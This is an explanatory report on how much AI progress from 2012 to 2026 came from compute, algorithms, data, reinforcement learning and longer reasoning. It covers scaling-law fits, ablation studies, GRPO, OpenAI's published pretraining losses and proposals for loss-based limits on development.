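The 44-fold gain is sensitive to details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. The choice of performance target matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that extra compute soon brings an old method up to an easy target, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, the old method might need unlimited compute to reach it, and algorithms then seem to account for almost all the progress.

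Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was probably too low because it leaves out the ideas that first made a capability possible. They guessed that matching the Go program AlphaGo by enlarging DQN, a 2013 system that learned Atari games, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining old networks. They collected results for 231 models on Wikipedia text and Penn Treebank, most of them from published papers, and fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. In place of the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, they used

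effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective tokens = D × e^(ht)

where t is the model's publication date in years, and g and h are growth rates that the fit determines. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the formula credits the difference to four years of better methods. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

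Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods improved performance from 2014 to 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where actual compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute.

For particular pairs of models, they also divided the improvement in perplexity among its causes. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. RNNs, or recurrent neural networks, are the older family of designs that includes the LSTM.

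| From | To | Larger model | More text | Better use of parameters and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

The bottom row is the strongest numerical support for OpenAI's account of GPT-3, because about 93% of the improvement over an early Transformer language model came from model size and the quantity of text. But the fit can't separate better text from better use of the same text, so the remaining 7% includes both. It also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good on any given date. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation.

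### Looking for the 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate this gain with an ablation experiment. They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
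| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the 2017 Transformer's encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function, which sets how a unit responds to its input | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Less than 1.05-fold |

These gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of four components predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but switching all four back to their older versions at once made only a 1.33-fold difference. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Other studies that multiply separate gains may therefore overestimate the total.

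Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, made the small network 7.9 times more efficient. Published estimates put the further gains at about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

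The researchers then tested whether any of the gains grew with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The 1.9 is the unavoidable loss. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Its gain is the ratio of compute at which the two losses are equal, and every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies that gain by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. Going from 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP takes seven such increases, which raise the gain from about 8 to several thousand.

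Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the compute budget for 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From that rule to Chinchilla's division between parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

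Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The components in the ablation table hardly changed the exponent, so they would save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

This result also explains why the earlier statistical study by Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with a range from 3 to 46. Their formula assumed that the Transformer lowered the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not represent an advantage that grows with scale. Larger Transformers also came later, so the extra advantage could only be attributed to the passage of time.

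### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so the largest was less than a quarter the size of the smallest GPT-3 model. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. According to Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP each, so the calculation extends the line by a factor of about 100,000 in compute. The 2023 compute budget is also modest, at 1/24 of what GPT-3 used in 2020, because it comes from the trend across many notable models.

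Over that distance, a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The paper's original version gave 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold. LSTMs could also scale better than these results suggest, since few researchers have studied how to scale them and the right settings might improve their exponent. On the other hand, the networks read passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably have favoured the Transformer more, since LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

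Over equal periods, the remaining gap between Gundlach and colleagues' total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 would be larger than the 6.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Their total covers the eleven years from 2012, whereas the 22,000 covers only the nine from 2014. If the compute requirement halved every eight months for eleven years, the 22,000 would become roughly 90,000 and the gap would be more than 25-fold.

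The exponents clearly differ within the range of the experiments, which is enough to support scale dependence even if the totals don't match. The exact size of the gain at GPT-3's scale is much less certain.

### A rate that depends on the starting point

Algorithmic gains can depend on scale, which makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, these models' compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. (Based on the fitted exponents, compute growth of about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce that figure.) Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the same models have a constant 2-fold gain, so the rate of progress is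 zero.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% measures how far a developer would have fallen behind by staying with LSTMs. It doesn't show whether anyone has improved the Transformer in the meantime, and in this example nobody has.

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this to argue against the common claim that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year. The writer, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have brought less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year.

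A scale-dependent algorithmic change may seem minor, or even harmful, in a small test, so a developer may need a large training run to discover that it works. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the history of such changes as weak evidence against extrapolating past rates of algorithmic progress.

### Better data

Better training data can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues used the same text in all their experiments, so they didn't measure this effect. Comparing datasets by loss is also difficult, because a model trained on encyclopaedias will predict encyclopaedias well whether or not it is more capable in general.

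The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, a recent Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's larger dataset, which includes a lot of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Millidge suggested testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

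Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which imitates GPT-2's training text and has about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model's performance. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

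At 10^19 FLOP, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects hardly depended on each other, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or a little under 2-fold a year, and data accounts for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

The 3.7-fold gain from recipes fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' results. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest change in the earlier study. It mostly covers small refinements like those the ablations tested.

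Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models. Their biggest runs used about 31,000 times less compute than GPT-3. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can still learn what is useful from mediocre text. Developers of the largest models also train them on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, up to 100 times more. Strict filtering would force them to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection.

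They add that saving compute probably wasn't the main contribution of the work on recipes. As models and clusters of chips grew, gradients became unstable, memory ran out and training slowed sharply, and much of the research went into preventing these problems. The benefit of that research barely shows up in a 10^19-FLOP experiment, because none of this happens at that size. They also didn't test synthetic data, though the large companies use it widely.

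It is also unclear how much of the gain from data carries over to tasks outside the tests. When developers prepare text that resembles the tests, scores can rise faster than usefulness. Millidge compares this to parents coaching a child for one exam from birth. UltraFineWeb is a broad web collection, but its developers selected text by its effect on model performance, and the benefit of that selection would show up more readily in multiple-choice tests than in many practical tasks.

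Comparing costs gives a rough check on these numbers. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, while GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. This 600-fold saving is real, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at how it breaks down: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. On that breakdown, the gain apart from hardware is 100-fold in seven years, again just under 2-fold a year.

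### Why recent estimates disagree

Studies of newer models give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability. According to Epoch AI's summary, the paper's main method gives about 6-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

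| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Test scores of small Transformers, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability estimated from many benchmarks | 6-fold |
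| MIRI | Capability of 2023–2025 models, including later training stages | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of development. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while MIRI's estimate also includes what developers do afterwards, such as training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute. These models also use more compute for every answer, which a measure based on training compute doesn't include.

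The word "catch-up" in MIRI's title matters because the post measures how quickly developers can match a level of ability that some model has already reached. It does this by drawing a line through the models that matched it with the least compute. Such models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the earlier model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model without reducing the compute needed for the next advance.

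Few models have known training compute and comparable scores, so single cases can distort the results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If algorithms improved that fast every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. More likely, the two companies had methods of different quality at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared individual models in this way and found yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. It describes the method as quite unreliable.

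Statistical models have the opposite weakness because they usually leave out such differences. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimates of how much each contributed will be wrong. According to a calculation by the economist Parker Whitfill, reported by Epoch AI, the true growth rate could therefore be as low as one-ninth of what one of these studies found.

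The range of estimates matters for rules based on a compute threshold, which *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns will fail once dangerous models need less compute than the threshold. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It would fall to a hundredth of today's level in a little over four years at the slowest rate and in less than 14 months at the fastest.

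A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, counting every stage of training. The researcher admits that this rate is hard to reconcile with actual models. It implies that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, is a million times more efficient, though the two designs aren't very different. Better data and scale-dependent changes may explain much of the gap, but the researcher doubts that they explain all of it.

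In a simpler comparison, the open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, the collection of exams mentioned earlier. The same researcher estimates that this amounts to a 2-fold to 5-fold gain a year, which seems a reasonable range for pretraining and data together over the longer period. The faster rates may accurately describe how quickly developers can now copy an existing ability, rather than how quickly they extend the best one.

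### What an unchanged method can claim

Patel and Han's figures allow a rough breakdown of progress since GPT-2. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute about every six months, which is 4-fold a year and about 4,000-fold over six years. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 69% of the progress, a 12-fold gain from data for 21%, and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes for 11%. By this measure, keeping the learning algorithm and architecture of 2019 would have reduced progress in pretraining by about a tenth.

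This supports the loose reading of an "unchanged" method much better than the strict one. Developers made most of their gains in pretraining without a new principle of learning, but they did a great deal of work on the training data. The shares also depend heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. With compute still growing 4-fold a year, compute's share falls to 56% if all other improvements together are worth 3-fold a year, and to 38% if they are worth 10-fold. None of these figures comes from experiments at the scale of today's largest models.

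For the longer period that includes the switch to Transformers, any division has a deeper problem. In round numbers, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that Transformers had an 8-fold gain over LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and a 3,000-fold gain at 10^22. Suppose the field went from LSTMs at the smaller budget to Transformers at the larger one:

| Order of the changes | Share from the new method | Share from compute |
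|---|---|---|
| Switch to Transformers, then scale up | 9% | 91% |
| Scale up LSTMs, then switch to Transformers | 33% | 67% |

Both rows have the same start point, end point and total. The shares differ because much of the progress required both the Transformer and the extra compute, and that part is credited to whichever came second. Shapley values average the shares from the two orders, which gives the Transformer about 21% here, but this is a convention for dividing the credit, not a measurement of what caused the progress.

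Some methods also contribute mainly by letting developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern form of the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent, which is close to the simple update rule described in the first section. With small batches and the right settings, the modern optimiser improved on plain gradient descent by less than 2-fold. With batches of more than 128 passages, they found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer with plain gradient descent. Large training runs need big batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so a change that looks minor in the ablation results may have been necessary for much of the growth in compute.

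## Which kinds of compute have driven progress since GPT-4

The estimates in the previous section mostly concern pretraining, which used nearly all the compute that went into models like GPT-3. Since 2024, developers have also used a lot of compute to train the pretrained model further by reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, and to let the finished model write out long reasoning before it answers. The latter is called inference compute, and it is needed again for every question. For about two years, these two uses seem to have brought larger gains than bigger pretraining runs did.

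### Disappointment with larger models

By late 2024, GPT-4 was more than a year and a half old, and the big companies were mostly releasing smaller models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written that December, noted that Anthropic had promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, then quietly dropped the release date. Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's new model, Orion, was better than its predecessors, but it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to better models, just as that assumption might be failing.

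The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the gloomy reading. By its account, which Understanding AI summarises, Claude 3.5 Opus trained well and improved as much as its size implied. Anthropic used it to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Selling Opus made less sense because large models cost more to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for Sonnet. If this account is right, the large training run contributed to progress, but customers saw its effects only in a smaller model.

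OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's and found everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, compared with 9% for the smaller GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason at length, solved 87%. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

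GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that it had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has confirmed neither total. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch attributes this partly to how little compute developers had been using for reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning then raises the total from 101 to 110. A developer can therefore get a large improvement with 9% more compute, and can get it sooner by starting from a smaller model, which needs less compute for each attempt at a problem. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something quickly. Epoch expected this advantage to disappear, because once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises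 the total from 200 to 1,100.

### Learning from checked answers

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of that year's AIME problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the logarithm of the compute used for reasoning about each problem. The company didn't publish the algorithm.

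The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and is a simplified PPO. It works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its working.
2. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other attempts.
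4. It makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable, then moves on to new problems.

For an attempt with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. GRPO puts these advantages into the same clipped objective that OpenAI Five used, and adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Unlike PPO, it has no value estimate V, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including mistaken steps in an attempt that reached the right answer.

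DeepSeek applied this to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 without first showing it any worked solutions. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The attempts also became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, because longer working more often led to right answers. By DeepSeek's figures, training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, and turning it into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 more, or about 5% of the original amount. This is the early phase that Epoch described, in which the added training takes relatively little compute.

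If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and a network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof. Pretraining provides the head start, as hand-made rewards did for OpenAI Five and human games did for AlphaStar. In this sense, the new stage depended on the earlier scaling of pretraining.

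Whether this counts as a new method again depends on the reading. The update rule closely resembles one from 2017 and the network is still a transformer, so on the loose reading developers scaled an existing method. On the strict reading they clearly did more than that, because they had to collect problems with reliable checkers, build systems that write and grade millions of attempts, and discover that the combination worked. Long thinking also falls outside the five categories from the first section, which cover only how developers make a model. Each token takes a forward pass, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer uses roughly 100 times as much compute on the question as one that gives the answer directly.

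### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and others, comes closest to a public scaling law for reinforcement learning of this kind. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. The researchers regularly tested the model on problems they had held back, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share it solved:

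R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. With B = 1, the model has made three-quarters of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid, so compute beyond that can add only the remaining 10%.

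The researchers repeated the same training, changing one design choice at a time, to see how each affected the curve. Most choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens or scale the advantages, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. A few changed the ceiling. Doing the network's last calculation with higher numerical precision, an engineering fix, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, which no amount of compute could have done without the fix. Some designs that led early on had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared them only in short runs would have picked the wrong one.

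The team combined the best choices into a recipe and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely. This forecast was much more modest than OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, because it covered only one doubling of compute on one kind of problem. A larger model also had a higher performance ceiling, which suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other. A developer who has already got most of the gain from reinforcement learning on one model can pretrain a better model and apply reinforcement learning to that.

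### Thinking for longer than in training

Longer thinking also stopped helping beyond some point, at least in the first reasoning models. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models by whether they keep improving when given more compute for a task than they ever had in training. If a model wrote at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in training, one kind of scaling lets it improve only up to about 100,000 tokens. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 behaved this way. The other kind, which he calls compute extrapolation, lets the model keep improving at a million tokens or more. He believes developers only began to master it in the year before he wrote, and perhaps only in some subjects.

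His definition guards against one easy mistake. A single enormous task in training would technically raise the maximum without teaching the model much. So he takes as the limit, N, the amount of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. He then describes a method by two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope, p, compares actual performance beyond N with what the earlier trend, f, would predict:

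actual performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

where C is the compute spent on the task. If a model solves 60% of problems at N, the trend predicts 70% at ten times N and the model manages 65%, then p is 0.5.

Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields where a model can check whether it is making progress, such as mathematics and hacking, and lower ones where progress is hard to recognise. Outsiders can rarely measure these ceilings because companies don't publish how much compute each task got in training. The ceilings still matter for forecasts. A model with a low ceiling does nearly as well as it can on an ordinary thinking budget. If the ceiling is high, someone who pays a thousand times more for one important problem may get an answer that routine tests gave no reason to expect.

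### Gains that don't show up in the loss

Companies rarely publish how their pretraining is progressing. An exception is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later, unnamed model. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

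Most of that improvement came late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, read the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large drop from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. He concluded that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's curve. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

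| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in the loss. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

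GPT-4.5 did better in the table than its reception suggests. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o without being a reasoning model, so the extra pretraining apparently helped, though the two models may also differ in later training. GPT-4.5 suffered by comparison with o1, which had come out earlier and gained 1.5 times as much at far lower cost.

Independent measurements also show progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April. Progress on METR's separate measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, sped up by about 40% in October. Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and visible working all arrived within a few months, so Epoch AI can't cleanly separate their effects. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Results on that test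 fit a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

### A sudden fall in 2026

Two days after OpenAI released its pretraining losses, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI published only 13 values for four years, and the second line rests on less than a year of releases, so one or two models could change its slope considerably.

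The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but doesn't rule it out, partly because the held-out data set is small. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published losses correct for this. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and part of the flat stretch would conceal real improvement.

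This can't easily explain the drop in 2026, which came long after the change. Microsoft provided a partial check by testing its own MAI-2 Base on the same code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokeniser, and got a loss of 0.819. thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that this is close to the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company has reached a loss well below anything OpenAI had in 2025, which would be odd if the fall came only from something peculiar to OpenAI's models.

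Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work. He says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post by the commenter gw, gives a fuller account based on public information. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company had far more chips than its last successful run had used, so it could follow with larger runs in quick succession. gw infers that GPT-6.2, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, came five or six months after Spud, and notes that outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three or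 four months.

On gw's account, the flat stretch was the anomaly and 2026 made up for it. The loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 between March 2023 and autumn 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is roughly twice the earlier slope and a quarter of the later one, which was 0.156 a year. If gw is right, the decline should soon slow to about the average rate. If the loss instead keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, that would be strong evidence against the catch-up explanation. gw calls this explanation a null hypothesis, not an established fact, and argues that METR should have included it.

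METR also investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the change. Late in 2026, nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may just have reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a single twofold speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's had a single one in late 2025, so no company has yet sped up twice. METR's access to Anthropic's internal records is a reason to take its view seriously. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind that view, so readers can't check whether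 or how METR ruled out the simpler explanation.

### What the fall is worth in compute

A scaling law can translate the drop into effective compute, but only with an assumption that nobody can check. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 29%. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss on OpenAI's code can go, so the avoidable part is unknown too. For a fall from 0.904 to 0.76, different floors give very different answers:

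| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss before and after | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.604 to 0.460 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.404 to 0.260 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.304 to 0.160 | 75-fold |

These figures are only illustrative, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to other text and older models. Even if the 19-fold rise in effective compute were exact, it could have come from 19 times as many operations with the old method, the same number with a method 19 times as efficient, or 5 times as many with a method about 4 times as efficient. Telling these apart would require OpenAI to publish each model's training compute alongside its loss, and preferably to train one of its older designs with a 2026 budget.

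If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as Karpathy thought, then by the same formula the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.876 implies a floor of about 0.79. That is impossible, because a later model has reached 0.76. Either GPT-4.5 got much less from its compute than the formula predicts, or the two losses aren't in the same units. Reports that OpenAI was struggling with pretraining fit the first explanation. The second fits the change of tokeniser, because with 5% fewer tokens the implied floor drops to about 0.64 and the contradiction disappears. So GPT-4.5, the best-known disappointment of this period, isn't firm evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

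Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and not only to more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these Claude models used at most five times as much. If developers had kept quadrupling training compute each year, it would have grown 64-fold in three years.

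According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Also, if Anthropic still uses its biggest models to write training data for the others, as SemiAnalysis said it did with Claude 3.5 Opus, some of the compute behind a smaller model is counted in the larger model's total. With those reservations, this is the strongest evidence so far that a forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have underestimated progress in 2026.

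Anthropic's loss curve itself adds less evidence. It falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the numbers to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. At the 2026 rate, a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months.

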